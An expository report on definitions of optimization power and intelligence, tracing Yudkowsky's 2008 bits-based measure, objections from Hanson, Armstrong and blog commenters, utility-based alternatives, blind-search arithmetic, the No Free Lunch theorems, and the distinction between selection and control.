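# Does intelligence scale with optimization power? How the answer depends on the definition of intelligence

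## The question and the terms it uses

In the theory of intelligence, to optimize is to move a system toward outcomes that rank high on some ordering and that chance would almost never produce. People optimize when they design bridges or win chess games, and natural selection does it without a mind. Intelligence scales with optimization power if more intelligent things achieve more improbable results, and if more improbable results come from greater intelligence.

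Natural selection produced butterflies, which no engineer can yet build. It worked without foresight. Variations arose by chance, those that helped their carriers reproduce became more common, and the changes accumulated over a very long time. In *Optimization*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) called evolution "stupid by human standards" even while admitting that we can't build a butterfly. His reason was that human engineers use vastly less time and material than a global ecosystem of millions of evolving species, and he thought they were catching up fast. Evolution therefore ranks above human engineers if only results count, but probably below them if the resources used count too.

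### Where the question arose

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, worked out most of the vocabulary in blog posts during 2008, while arguing with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson had been estimating future growth rates from past trends. Yudkowsky answered in June with *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (2008), an essay that retells the history of life as a series of improbably good designs, each produced by an optimization process. He wrote that Hanson was looking at populations and resource use, whereas he was looking at the production of improbable patterns.

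*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints Hanson's reply of 23 June next to the essay. Hanson accepted the essay's description of his side but complained that Yudkowsky gave no theoretical argument for treating changes in the optimization process, such as the step from natural selection to human culture, as the main cause of faster growth. The history also did not seem to him to fit Yudkowsky's account, which appears to make the arrival of humans a much larger change than the arrival of farming or industry. The three look about equally large when measured by the change in growth rates.

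Yudkowsky skipped the definitions in his June essay and spent part of September and October writing them. In November he and Robin Hanson began their main debate, on whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly ("foom"). He defined the terms for an argument about AI, but natural selection was one of his two main examples from the start, and most of the terms apply to it equally well.

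### A car and a heap of its parts

The *search space* is the set of all outcomes or designs that could have come about. In Yudkowsky's example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains about 10<sup>29</sup> atoms, it is every possible arrangement of those atoms. Hardly any of these arrangements are vehicles. If you drew one at random in every Planck interval (a unit of time far shorter than any clock can measure), many ages of the universe would pass before you got a wagon with wheels, let alone an engine. A search space can also consist of possible futures, as it does for someone making a plan. A chess player who wants to win is looking for a small set of futures among many legal ones.

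To say that the car is better than the heap, one needs a *preference ordering*, a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. A driver ranks a working Corolla above one with a scrambled air conditioner, and ranks both above a pile of metal. The ranking does not specify how much better one outcome is than another. It also need not be held by anyone. Natural selection has no wishes, but an observer can attribute to it an ordering that ranks designs higher if they replicate more efficiently. Yudkowsky grants that this is an approximation, for humans as well as for evolution, since neither has fully consistent preferences. The approximation fails completely if, for example, gene variant A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A, because no ordering ranks all three replacements as improvements.

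In the first comment under the September post, Hanson raised the concern that without some limit on the possible preferences, one might explain any behavior as the optimization of something. Yudkowsky answered that attributing a preference ordering to a system has to be justified by the predictions it allows. *Optimization* (2026), a topic page on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts his posts, illustrates this test with two examples. Yudkowsky last edited the page in May of that year. In the first example, you can predict that the chess program Stockfish will win without being able to predict its next move, so it helps to think of its moves in terms of where they lead. In the second, a ball on a rugged mountainside rolls down whichever slope is steepest under it until it drops into a pit and stays there, so anyone who treated the bottom of the mountain as its target would predict the wrong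 resting place.

The *baseline* is the set of probabilities that the outcomes would have without optimization. For the Corolla, it might be a random shuffle of the atoms or of the finished parts. A working car is very unlikely in both cases, but a good deal less so in the second, because the parts have already been made. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) uses a more general version, a default distribution over outcomes, which can represent what we expect if we do nothing or if we take some default action. Improbability is always relative to the chosen baseline, so a car is not improbable if the baseline includes a car factory.

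Yudkowsky reports that when he speaks on this topic, someone usually says that the talk of shaken-up atoms resembles a creationist argument: shaking a box of atoms will not produce a rabbit, so there must have been a designer. He agrees that shaking the box will not produce a rabbit, but says the argument leaves out natural selection. Complexity can build up because selection is not random, even though the mutations it acts on are.

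An *optimization process* is anything that reliably moves a system toward outcomes that rank high on some ordering, whether or not it has a mind. The word "reliably" excludes luck. Yudkowsky said he would use the label only for something that reaches the same goal on several occasions and from different starting conditions. The outcome does not have to be the best possible. A small fraction of the search space consists of cars that are faster, safer and more economical than a Corolla, so the Corolla is optimized without being optimal. You could say the same of a wooden wagon, which nobody has ever made by cutting and nailing boards at random.

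The remaining term is *resources*, meaning whatever a process uses up or draws on: time, computation, energy, materials, trials, money, authority over other people. It is hard to say where the process ends and its resources begin. One commenter on the September post wrote that he might manage to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but on a desert island probably only a litter, or at best a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky replied that this was partly why he preferred "optimization process" to "optimizer". He pointed out that a nuclear power plant takes more than one person or crew; it takes an economy and a history of science. The reply seems right about power plants, but it leaves open how to rate the commenter, who is the same man in both places.

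It is also easy to mistake a system's resources for its output. Yudkowsky once heard a senior AI researcher propose to quantify a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. This reminded him of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's complaint that people count lines of code as lines produced when they ought to count them as lines spent. A machine with a lot of memory has a lot of resources to use, but how much it achieves with them is a separate question.

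### Optimization power and optimization effort

In most of Yudkowsky's writing, *optimization power* is an output. It measures, in bits, how improbable an outcome at least as good as the one achieved would have been against the baseline. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), uses the same phrase for an input. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of his chapter on how fast machine intelligence might grow, explains his "optimization power" as the effort that goes into making a system smarter. He contrasts it with "recalcitrance", his word for how hard it is to make the system smarter through that effort.

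Bostrom's optimization power and Yudkowsky's can differ by any amount. A team that works for ten years on a machine that never runs has applied a lot of Bostrom's and produced none of Yudkowsky's. Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is an example of the opposite, which Yudkowsky himself gave in reply to a commenter. The programmers did a fixed amount of work before the first game, and could then run the program to win as many games as they liked. Each of those games ended in a position that random moves would be very unlikely to reach against a strong opponent.

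Yudkowsky used the term both ways, so the confusion is not only a difference between his usage and Bostrom's. The June 2008 essay sums up the history of Earth as "optimization power in, and optimized products out". It also says that natural selection exerted roughly constant optimization power on the human lineage, where the term can only mean an input. This has confused readers. In a much later comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the October post in which Yudkowsky set out the measure, a reader said that he had reread the post and realized he had been "thinking sloppily about power vs effort for years".

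In a third usage, intelligence and optimization power mean the same thing. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, takes the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and calls it the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. Under this usage, intelligence scales with optimization power by definition.

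In this report, *optimization power* always means the output. *Optimization effort* always means the input, which is the search, design work or selection that goes into a task. It includes what Bostrom calls optimization power.

### Four questions in one

"Intelligence scales with optimization power" can mean at least four things, and people who disagree about it are quite often answering different ones.

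The first question is whether, when two systems have the same task and equal resources, the more intelligent one reaches less probable outcomes. The condition about resources matters a lot. Tim Tyler, another commenter on the September post, observed that if you ignore the time, the resources and the number of candidates a method has to evaluate, the "best" method is usually exhaustive search, which tries everything. It will find the best design in any finite space, but nobody would call it clever. A different reader thought it odd to tie intelligence to effects on the world, because then a man who loses his limbs becomes much less intelligent. Yudkowsky answered that the man has lost optimization power, which is the ability to shape the world. He defined intelligence as the efficient use of time, computation, senses and limbs in optimizing, so someone who still got his way without limbs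 would have to be very intelligent. On that definition, the more intelligent of two systems with equal resources does reach less probable outcomes, almost by construction, but other definitions don't guarantee this.

One can also reason backward from an improbable good outcome to what produced it. *Measuring Optimization Power* claims that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimization processes that produce them. Yudkowsky's example in the September post is alien machinery adrift in space. If its cables turned out to be flexible superconductors that carry large currents at high temperature, you could infer that something had optimized them, even without knowing what the electricity was for. But an optimization process need not be a mind. Evolution, for example, produced butterflies without one. Concluding that something intelligent made the cables therefore requires a further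 premise, about either how the process worked or what resources it used.

Another question is whether spending more optimization effort on building a mind makes that mind more intelligent. The effort might be natural selection acting on early humans or engineers working on a program. This question is about cause and effect, and unlike the answer to the equal-resources question, its answer is not "yes" by definition under any of the usual accounts of intelligence. The answer depends on how much harder each gain is than the one before, which could differ between kinds of mind.

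The last question is whether more intelligence keeps adding control over events. Hanson commented under the October post that it was not yet clear what distinguished Yudkowsky's measure from wealth and power, which also let people achieve goals that were unlikely beforehand. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes meeting the same objection in *The mistake of conflating intelligence*. He had told someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind, and Patel conceded that he had basically defined intelligence as power. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a different objection from a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who disputes the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly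 large gain in power. One can share his doubt and still think that some intelligence is much more useful than none.

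## Optimization power measured in bits

To work out the optimization power behind an outcome, you need a preference ordering and a baseline. *Measuring Optimization Power* then gives a short recipe. Find every possible outcome that ranks at least as high as the one the process achieved. Add up their baseline probabilities, which tells you how often chance alone would do this well or better. Take the base-2 logarithm of that number and change its sign. If x is the outcome achieved, y is an outcome drawn from the baseline, and P stands for baseline probability, the formula is:

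OP(x) = −log<sub>2</sub> P(y ranks at least as high as x)

Each extra bit halves the probability that chance would produce a result at least as good. A result that chance would match or beat once in a million tries corresponds to 19.9 bits of optimization, and a one-in-a-trillion result to 39.9. Yudkowsky used logarithms because most interesting cases are far less likely than that. You would have to randomly reorder the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

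### Eight states

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute worked through a simple example. A system ranks its eight possible states from best to worst, and each state is equally likely under the baseline.

| State reached | States at least as good | Baseline probability of doing this well | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Second best | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Third best | 3 | 3/8 | 1.4 |
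| Fourth best | 4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Worst | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The worst state is as improbable as the best, at one in eight, but it scores zero because all eight states are at least as good as it is. The formula thus separates outcomes that are both good and improbable from those that are only improbable. For example, any exact arrangement of a scrap heap is improbable, but nearly every other arrangement would be just as good.

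Bits from independent tasks add up. Suppose a system hits a target that fills a quarter of the space in one task (2 bits) and an eighth of the space in another (3 bits). Chance would do both only one time in 32, which is 5 bits. Armstrong requires that the system's own preferences treat the tasks as independent, and this has to be read quite strictly. The sum is exact if "at least as good" means at least as good on both tasks. Suppose instead that the system adds its ranks on the two tasks, so that a gain on one makes up for a loss on the other. If each task has eight possible outcomes, getting the second-best on the first task and the best on the second now ranks equal to the reverse. Three of the 64 possible pairs are then at least as good, instead of two, and the score falls from 5 bits to 4.4.

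Adding bits also gives anything that repeats the same job a higher total. A commenter under the October post imagined a machine that solves an eight-state puzzle. It earns 3 bits for solving the puzzle once and 6 for solving it twice, although nobody would say it became more powerful in between. The commenter suggested using the total to measure what the machine did on those particular occasions, and the expected number of bits per attempt to measure how powerful it is. A run of bad luck would then make us underestimate the machine's power, as it would with any other average.

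### More space, more bits

Tim Tyler, who had raised the problem of exhaustive search in September, complained that the number seemed to be "more a function of the size of the problem space than anything else". He thought "factor" was a better word than "power".

One of his later examples illustrates this by comparing the search for the smallest prime between a million and a billion with the search for the smallest prime between a million and a trillion. The answer to both is 1,000,003, and the same method finds it. But if the baseline is a random number from the permitted range, the first answer scores 29.9 bits and the second 39.9. The solver gains ten bits from extra numbers that it never needed to look at. Armstrong accepted the objection and added his own example, an agent whose goal is to print the smallest non-negative integer it can. It prints 0, which is worth 33 bits if the printer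 has room for ten digits and 66 bits if it has room for twenty.

Real tasks often have no natural boundary on the set of options to search. For example, there are infinitely many possible programs to consider when looking for the shortest one that performs a given job. Tyler also mentioned compressing the human genome, where setting the limit on program size at one gigabyte or ten probably doesn't change the difficulty.

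The task can also limit the score. Another commenter described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads the next time someone flips it. Chance would achieve this about half the time, so the AI can never score more than about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere (a shell of machinery around a star) to power an endless search for evidence that the coin somehow survived. In general, no process can score higher than the best possible outcome does under the baseline, so a low score may indicate either a weak process or a modest goal.

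### Ten million identical bits

Tyler's examples change the size of the search space, but a commenter who signed as Toby got a strange result with the size fixed. He described two tasks that each require a program to output ten million bits. In the first, no two neighboring bits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the second, the output has to be an MP3 file of a nice-sounding song. Vastly more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits. Yet the second task seems to take much more intelligence than the first, which a few lines of code can do.

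Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy to us because we see the answer at once. We imagine a short program that prints the string, and our minds do the work of inventing that program without any apparent effort. A duller mind might struggle over every single bit, and the same mind might find it very easy to sing MP3s. For someone who can only submit random strings and hear "pass" or "fail", the identical bits really are the harder target. (Yudkowsky misremembered the task as one about alternating bits. That task also has exactly two solutions, so nothing in his argument changes.)

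He concluded that people who call the song harder are talking about impressiveness, a more complex notion than optimization power, and that we should build the complex notion out of the simple one. You need to know quite a lot about the audience to say how impressive a solution is. A human gives little credit for an answer that seems obvious, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would hardly ever find it. Yudkowsky thought this partly explained why people said AI had made no progress. They were measuring from the human level upward, and the machines of 2008 had not reached that level.

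Toby returned to the question under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), which Yudkowsky published two days after the October post. He agreed that if the tester only answers "good" or "bad", the tester that accepts fewer strings is harder to satisfy. But if it gives a grade and the program can adjust its output after each try, the identical bits are again much easier than the song. He also asked about a program that outputs 100 million bits encoding the solution to a large travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through many cities), where only two strings are acceptable. This scores 99,999,999 bits. If the output were ten million bits long, it would score exactly the same as the identical bits.

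Yudkowsky's position is consistent, but Toby seems right about what most people want from a measure of intelligence. In the same post, Yudkowsky argued that no search space is easy or hard in itself. On a smooth slope, natural selection would move in small steps, while a human could use the slope's first and second derivatives to jump ahead. He saw no reason to treat the difficulty for either one as the slope's true difficulty, so he used random selection as his baseline. That baseline is reasonable, but it means that the bits measure how rare the target was, and we can learn very little from them about the process that hit it.

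A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), an earlier post in which Armstrong asked whether anyone had an agreed definition, shows that the number of bits doesn't reflect how hard a problem is. The comment compares two puzzles. One is subtraction, where you get two numbers and must find what to add to the first to make the second. In the other, you get a logical formula and must set each variable to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Nobody knows a method for the second puzzle that is fast in all cases. Yet the two can be arranged so that a random guess has the same chance of success, and then a pocket calculator and a machine that solves every such logic puzzle get the same number of bits.

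Yudkowsky told Robin Hanson in a comment under the October post that he does not equate intelligence with raw bits in an arbitrary domain, and his definition of intelligence also includes resources and a range of domains. So even in his theory, a system that scores more bits on its task than another system scores on a different task is not necessarily more intelligent.

### What would have happened otherwise

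Every score depends on the baseline, which is what would have happened without the optimizer. Reaching the best of Armstrong's eight states scores 3 bits under a baseline where all eight are equally likely, but only 1 bit if that state would have come about half the time anyway.

There are at least two natural ways to imagine a process away, which are to replace it with random choices or to replace it with nothing. These baselines are very different in an online game, because a character usually stands still when its player walks away from the keyboard. A skilled player's result might be worth thousands of bits compared with random key presses. Compared with a character that is certain to stand still, any better result has a baseline probability of zero and is worth infinitely many bits, whether the player killed a dragon or picked up one coin.

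If the outcomes form a continuum, they can't simply be counted, so a baseline of random choice also requires choosing a probability distribution. A reader raised this in a comment on Yudkowsky's second post. Suppose the task is to make the largest possible cubic box, up to one meter on a side, and someone makes a box half a meter on a side. Its score depends on the baseline, and nothing about the box or its maker determines which baseline is correct. If every side length is equally likely, a random choice would do at least this well half the time, so the box is worth 1 bit. If every volume is equally likely, a random choice would do at least this well seven times in eight, so the box is worth about 0.2 bits.

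Armstrong found a deeper difficulty in his own example. When he wrote that all eight states were equally likely, he meant that they would be if the system did not exist. But each state describes the whole world, including whether the system exists. A world that contains the system and ends in the worst state may be impossible, because the system would have prevented it. To call such a world "the same" as one without the system, one has to decide which details to ignore.

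Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through streets you don't know. As with Stockfish, you can predict the result but not the moves. In the obvious baseline, the friend turns at random at each corner. You don't expect that to happen, since you expect to arrive by whatever route the friend chooses. To construct the baseline, you must forget that the friend is trying to get to the airport while keeping everything you know about the car and the roads. You can only do that if you have already identified the friend as the agent, so the measure is better at checking a suspected optimizer than at finding one.

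Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued about whether such a number describes the world at all. One objected that if you wrote an optimization algorithm and know where it will end up, its output does not surprise you, so it would seem to stop being an optimizer. Alex Altair, who researches the theory of optimization, answered that what matters is how surprised you would be if you believed no optimizer was present, even when you know that one is. His critic still disliked defining something physical in terms of probabilities, which are facts about somebody's beliefs.

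Another participant had a more practical objection. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and one can represent this by giving tacos a lower baseline probability in the desert. But the participant argued that working out that probability is nearly the whole problem of saying what makes some tasks harder than others, which is close to what the measure was for. This is probably the most serious objection to the measure in ordinary use, because the formula doesn't help with estimating the baseline probability, which is most of the difficulty.

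A well-chosen baseline can reverse Toby's result. Suppose that without optimization, the output would come from a computer running a randomly typed program. A string of ten million zeros would then be fairly likely, because a very short program prints it, and it would score a modest number of bits. Most songs need longer programs and would score more, which agrees much better with intuition. However, the scores now depend on the programming language. The baseline also no longer describes what would have happened without optimization, because in most situations there was never a computer running random programs.

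### High scores as evidence

The inference from a highly optimized outcome back to an optimization process can go wrong in two ways.

The first is to choose the preference ordering after the event. If 30 coin flips produce a random-looking string, an ordering that ranks exactly that string highest gives it 30 bits. To judge whether a mind wanted that string, Yudkowsky applies his test of prediction and asks whether the hypothesis shortens your description of what happened. Stating the goal would take as long as stating the 30 flips, so you save nothing and have no reason to believe in the mind. The hypothesis can shorten the description if the goal is simple or also predicts later strings.

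The formula also adds up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as good as the actual one, just as a p-value covers all outcomes at least as extreme. A commenter pointed out that proper Bayesian reasoning compares how likely the actual outcome is with an optimizer and without one. The number of bits covers only the case without one. If you know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

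### Gambles and the gaps between ranks

So far each process has had one definite outcome. Suppose instead that a system in Armstrong's example reaches the best state half the time and the fourth best the other half. These outcomes score 3 bits and 1 bit, so the system averages 2 bits, the same as one that always reaches the second-best state. Are these two performances equally good?

The ranking isn't enough to decide that. If the best state is worth ten trillion to the system and the others are worth 6 or less, an even chance of the best is far better than the second best for certain. If the second best is instead worth ten trillion minus one, the certain outcome is far better than the gamble. The order of the eight states and every score in bits are the same in both cases. Armstrong also considered treating optimization power like entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, which would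 add a bit for the uncertainty about which state occurs. The gamble would then score 3 bits, as much as the best state for certain, which can't be right.

Bits of optimization power don't measure how much better one outcome is than another. Armstrong had made the same complaint in his earlier post. He argued that bits measure how hard a solution would be to find by chance, and that an AI is nothing to fear if its solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Some of his readers thought the measure ought to behave this way. If half of all possible solutions already have a 99% chance of success, one bit is enough to get one of them, and another hundred bits can add at most one percentage point because the problem leaves no room for more. This is a fair defense of the measure, but anyone who makes it has to accept that you can't tell how valuable a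 result is from its bits.

Altair answers by distinguishing optimization, which he defines as only movement up an ordering, from agency. An agent has to choose between actions with uncertain results, so it needs numerical values for the outcomes. If the order from worst to best is A, B, C, D, E, the ranking doesn't determine whether to prefer a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D to a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. He argued that natural selection never has to make such a choice because it just generates mutations, some of which die out.

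*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), from the AI Safety Camp research program, gives reasons to doubt that the separation can last. We are uncertain about nearly all real environments, so to compare two agents in them we need to assign values to the states. We could use the bits as values and add up their expected amounts over time, but then we would be ranking agents by expected reward and no longer relying only on the order of the states.

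The same post identifies a problem that arises even without uncertainty, which is that the score depends on when the outcome is measured. An agent may let things get worse for a while in order to make them much better later, so it scores badly at an early deadline and well at a late one. We can't solve this by averaging over the whole period, because the outcomes are only ranked, and averaging "third best" and "seventh best" would require giving each outcome a numerical value. For an evolving lineage or a long-lived company, the choice of date might well determine the result of the comparison.

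### Replacing ranks with utilities

The obvious repair is to start from a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the average of some such number. But their theorem doesn't fix the scale. You can move the zero and change the size of the unit, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the new numbers describe the same preferences. A measure of optimization that changes when you do this therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

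This rules out several attempts to define optimization. In 2012 Altair tried to define it by how fast expected utility rises. One version of this idea divides the gain by the size of the starting expected utility. The resulting score doesn't depend on the unit of utility, but it still depends on where zero is set, so adding 100 to every utility changes the score.

John Wentworth's method does produce bits. He turns the utility function into a probability distribution in which each additional unit of utility doubles an outcome's probability. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows that the difference in bits between two actions equals the difference in their expected utilities, so doubling all the utilities doubles the difference in bits.

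That post also proposes its own measure. It takes the utility of each outcome above the worst possible one and calculates what share of the baseline's expected total comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Changes to the unit and zero point of the utility scale now cancel out. The post rejects this measure because the score depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. The score does depend on it, but the post is wrong that a sufficiently terrible impossible outcome could make the score arbitrarily low. Under the formula, such an outcome only pulls the score toward Yudkowsky's. If the eight states have utilities from 0 to 7, the best scores 2 bits on the new measure. If an impossible ninth state with a utility of minus one billion is added, the best scores almost exactly 3 bits.

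In August 2023 the same researchers wrote down what they wanted from a measure. It should compare an action with a default, and it should meet six formal requirements:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
- So does adding the same number to all of them.
- An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero.
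- An action with higher expected utility always scores higher.
- If you choose between two actions by lottery, your score is the average of their scores, weighted by the lottery's odds.

They added a seventh, informal requirement, which was that the measure should be interesting and not weird.

Yudkowsky's measure meets the second, third and sixth of these and fails the rest. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely by default. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives an even chance of the best and worst outcomes has an expected utility of only 2 but averages 0.79 bits. Doing nothing also scores above zero on average. Leaving Armstrong's eight states entirely to chance gives an average of about 1.1 bits, because no result scores below zero to offset the lucky ones.

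The main theorem is that any measure meeting all six formal requirements is expected utility with the zero placed at the default and some choice of unit. One such measure is the gain in expected utility divided by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. The six requirements are therefore compatible with each other but conflict with the seventh, that the measure be "interesting". Nobody has defined "interesting" formally, so this part of the result is a judgment, and the researchers called it moderately strong evidence. They left open the possibility that a subtler choice of unit could yield something new.

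Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who has worked at MIRI, suggested dropping the requirement about lotteries. His proposal first measures disturbance, which is how far a set of probabilities has moved from the default, whether for better or worse. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard quantity from information theory. An action's score is the smallest disturbance that would have been enough to do at least as well, so causing a larger disturbance than necessary doesn't raise the score. When an action makes things worse, its score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would bring things back to where they were.

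This meets the other five requirements and seems much closer to what one would want, but it has some odd results. Suppose a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default. Raising the chance of the good one to 75% scores 0.2 bits, and raising it to 99% scores 2.3. Making it certain scores infinitely many bits, because of the direction in which the formula compares the two sets of probabilities. In the other direction, certainty would score 1 bit, as it does for Yudkowsky. Without the lottery requirement, single outcomes also have no scores from which to build up the score of an action. We therefore can't say how optimized a butterfly is unless we first say what the alternatives were and how likely each had become.

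One reader doubted the requirements themselves. If you want income, a menial job may pay more than robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. The reader asked why the robbery should count as less optimization when it is surely harder to pull off. The reply was that we may only want to credit useful optimization. Both intuitions are sensible, but they lead to different measures, one of difficulty and one of benefit. Yudkowsky's bits are closer to a measure of difficulty, but they only capture how hard an outcome is to reach by random search.

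### Comparisons that survive

The number is safest to use for comparing results on the same task with the same baseline. Suppose two chess programs start from the same position against the same opponent, and one ends the game in a position worth 50 bits while the other ends in one worth 40. The first did better by the stated ordering, and a result at least as good as its own would occur by chance about a thousand times less often. For programs that play many games, one can compare averages, but these don't measure how valuable the results were.

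In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky wrote that measuring how rare equally good solutions are also helps to compare minds with different preferences. It does if the minds act on the same set of outcomes with the same baseline, because we can then compare the sizes of the targets they hit. It doesn't help much with the AI and its coin, because the AI's preferences cap its score at one bit however capable it is. There is also no common scale on which a bridge scored at 200 bits is a greater achievement than a chess game scored at 50, because each figure would change with the boundaries of its search space.

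In practice, hardly anyone will have such figures. Yudkowsky said that you can't calculate optimization power on any real-world problem, and he offered it as an ideal to compare methods against, like perfect Bayesian reasoning. The measure also ignores how much work the search takes. A process that finds the best of a million designs on its third attempt scores 19.9 bits, the same as one that tries all million.

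## What optimization costs with trial and error, feedback and prediction

A bicycle lock with four dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, has 10,000 settings. Only one opens it, so opening the lock always scores 13.3 bits against a baseline of random settings. The work required depends on what the person opening it knows and can find out.

A thief who tries the settings of a lock with four ten-digit dials at random, without repeating any, needs about 5,000 tries on average and 10,000 at worst. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct digit, the thief can solve one dial at a time, which takes at most 40 tries. The owner, who knows the code, needs one try.

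The click saves work because it lets the thief solve each dial separately. The tries for the four dials then add up (10 + 10 + 10 + 10), whereas on the silent lock they multiply (10 × 10 × 10 × 10). With eight dials, the silent lock would take up to 100 million tries and the clicking one up to 80. The thief also learns more from each try. The first try on the silent lock gives on average about 0.0015 bits of information about the code, because it will almost certainly fail and rule out only one setting. Testing a first digit on a clicking dial gives about 0.47 bits.

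A cleverer thief could turn all four dials together, leave each one where it clicks, and open the lock within ten settings. This thief gets the same feedback but uses it better. Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence includes efficiency because of differences like this.

The owner's single try is a little misleading because somebody first had to obtain the owner's 13.3 bits of information about the code, perhaps by reading a label or going through thousands of settings. You can count that work or leave it out, but the comparison is only fair if you do the same for everyone.

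### The return on blind search

Most tasks have better and worse outcomes, not just success and failure. If you draw n candidates at random from the baseline and keep the best one, the expected number of bits is the same for every task, as long as ties are rare.

By the definition of the score, a single draw gets at least b bits with probability 2<sup>−b</sup>. This works out to an average of 1.44 bits (1 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). Now add more draws, one at a time. The nth draw is the best so far with probability 1/n, because each of the n draws is equally likely to be the best. If it does beat the old record, it beats it by 1.44 bits on average, however high the record was. This is because half of all draws that score at least 10 bits also score at least 11, half of those score at least 12, and so on, just as when you start from zero. The nth draw therefore adds an average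 of 1.44/n bits, and the total is

average bits = 1.44 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ log<sub>2</sub> n + 0.8

A thousand tries yield an average of 10.8 bits, and a million yield 20.8. Each further bit doubles the number of tries, so an average of 50 bits takes about 630 trillion tries. Prior knowledge that lets you draw only from the best 1,024th of the search space gives you ten bits before you start, but each bit after that still doubles the number of tries.

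John Wentworth applied the same arithmetic to hiring in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021). Requiring above-median math skills uses one bit of selection, since half of all people pass. To find one person who meets k bits of requirements, you have to test about 2<sup>k</sup> people. There are fewer than ten billion people, so you run out at about 33 bits (he rounds to 34) even if you test everyone alive. Training scales much better because, as with the clicking lock, you add instead of multiplying: teaching someone two skills takes roughly the sum of the times for each.

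Wentworth admits that real skills are correlated, which makes the exponential less steep, and that we mostly don't know how to train people. He thinks schools and companies mainly select people rather than train them, because a training program needs some test of whether it works, and once you have the test, using it to select people usually takes fewer resources than training them, provided you don't need too many bits of selection.

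The ceiling applies to picking from a fixed pool. A search that makes new candidates by modifying its last winner, as natural selection does, can find far better candidates than one round of sampling would. But this only works if modified versions of a good design are more likely to be good than random designs are.

### Why no method wins everywhere

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that without some such regularity, no method has an advantage. They take a finite search space and a finite set of grades. A problem is any assignment of grades to candidates, and a method is any rule for choosing the next untested candidate on the basis of the grades so far. Their theorem compares two methods, a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub>, over all possible problems f:

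Σ<sub>f</sub> P(grades | f, m, a<sub>1</sub>) = Σ<sub>f</sub> P(grades | f, m, a<sub>2</sub>)

Here "grades" means a particular sequence of results from m different tries. If you give every problem equal weight, the two methods are equally likely to produce any given sequence, so any measure of success that depends only on the grades has the same average for both. Climbing hills is on average no better than descending them for finding the highest point, and neither is better than random search without repeats.

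An example with three candidates shows why. Each can be good or bad, so there are eight possible problems. If you test the first candidate and it is good, four problems remain. The second candidate is good in two of them, and so is the third. The result of the first test therefore doesn't help you choose between the other two, whatever rule you use.

Any method that beats blind search on some problems must therefore do worse than blind search on the rest. Wolpert and Macready say a method's average performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems that come up. The thief who listens for clicks is well aligned with locks that click at the correct digits. If a lockmaker builds in decoy clicks at wrong digits, that thief will do worse than a deaf one. You also can't avoid this by switching to whichever method is doing better. Wolpert and Macready point out that without further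 assumptions, a method's record so far on a problem doesn't justify any prediction about how it will do on the rest of it.

A method can still do well on a wide range of real problems, because the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, and almost all of those are patternless. For example, if there are 1,000 designs and each one either works or doesn't, there are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible problems, and fewer than one in 2<sup>100</sup> of them has a description shorter than 900 bits. The problems engineers meet are not a random sample of this set. A slightly thicker beam usually behaves much like the original, and a method that relies on this will do well on a great many tasks. The theorem also counts only the number of different tries, not the time and computation used to choose each one, so two methods that tie in the theorem can still need very different amounts of both.

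### Selection and control

A thief can fail thousands of times and still open a lock, but many tasks don't allow so many failures. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that Yudkowsky's idea of an optimization process lumps together two different things, which he calls *selection* and *control*.

A selection process makes a candidate, evaluates it and tries again, and only its final choice matters. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a computer method that makes random changes to a solution and accepts changes for the worse less and less often as it runs. A control process gets only one path through the world, so it can't try several and keep the best. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to steer by its sensors, and each turn affects which turns are available afterward.

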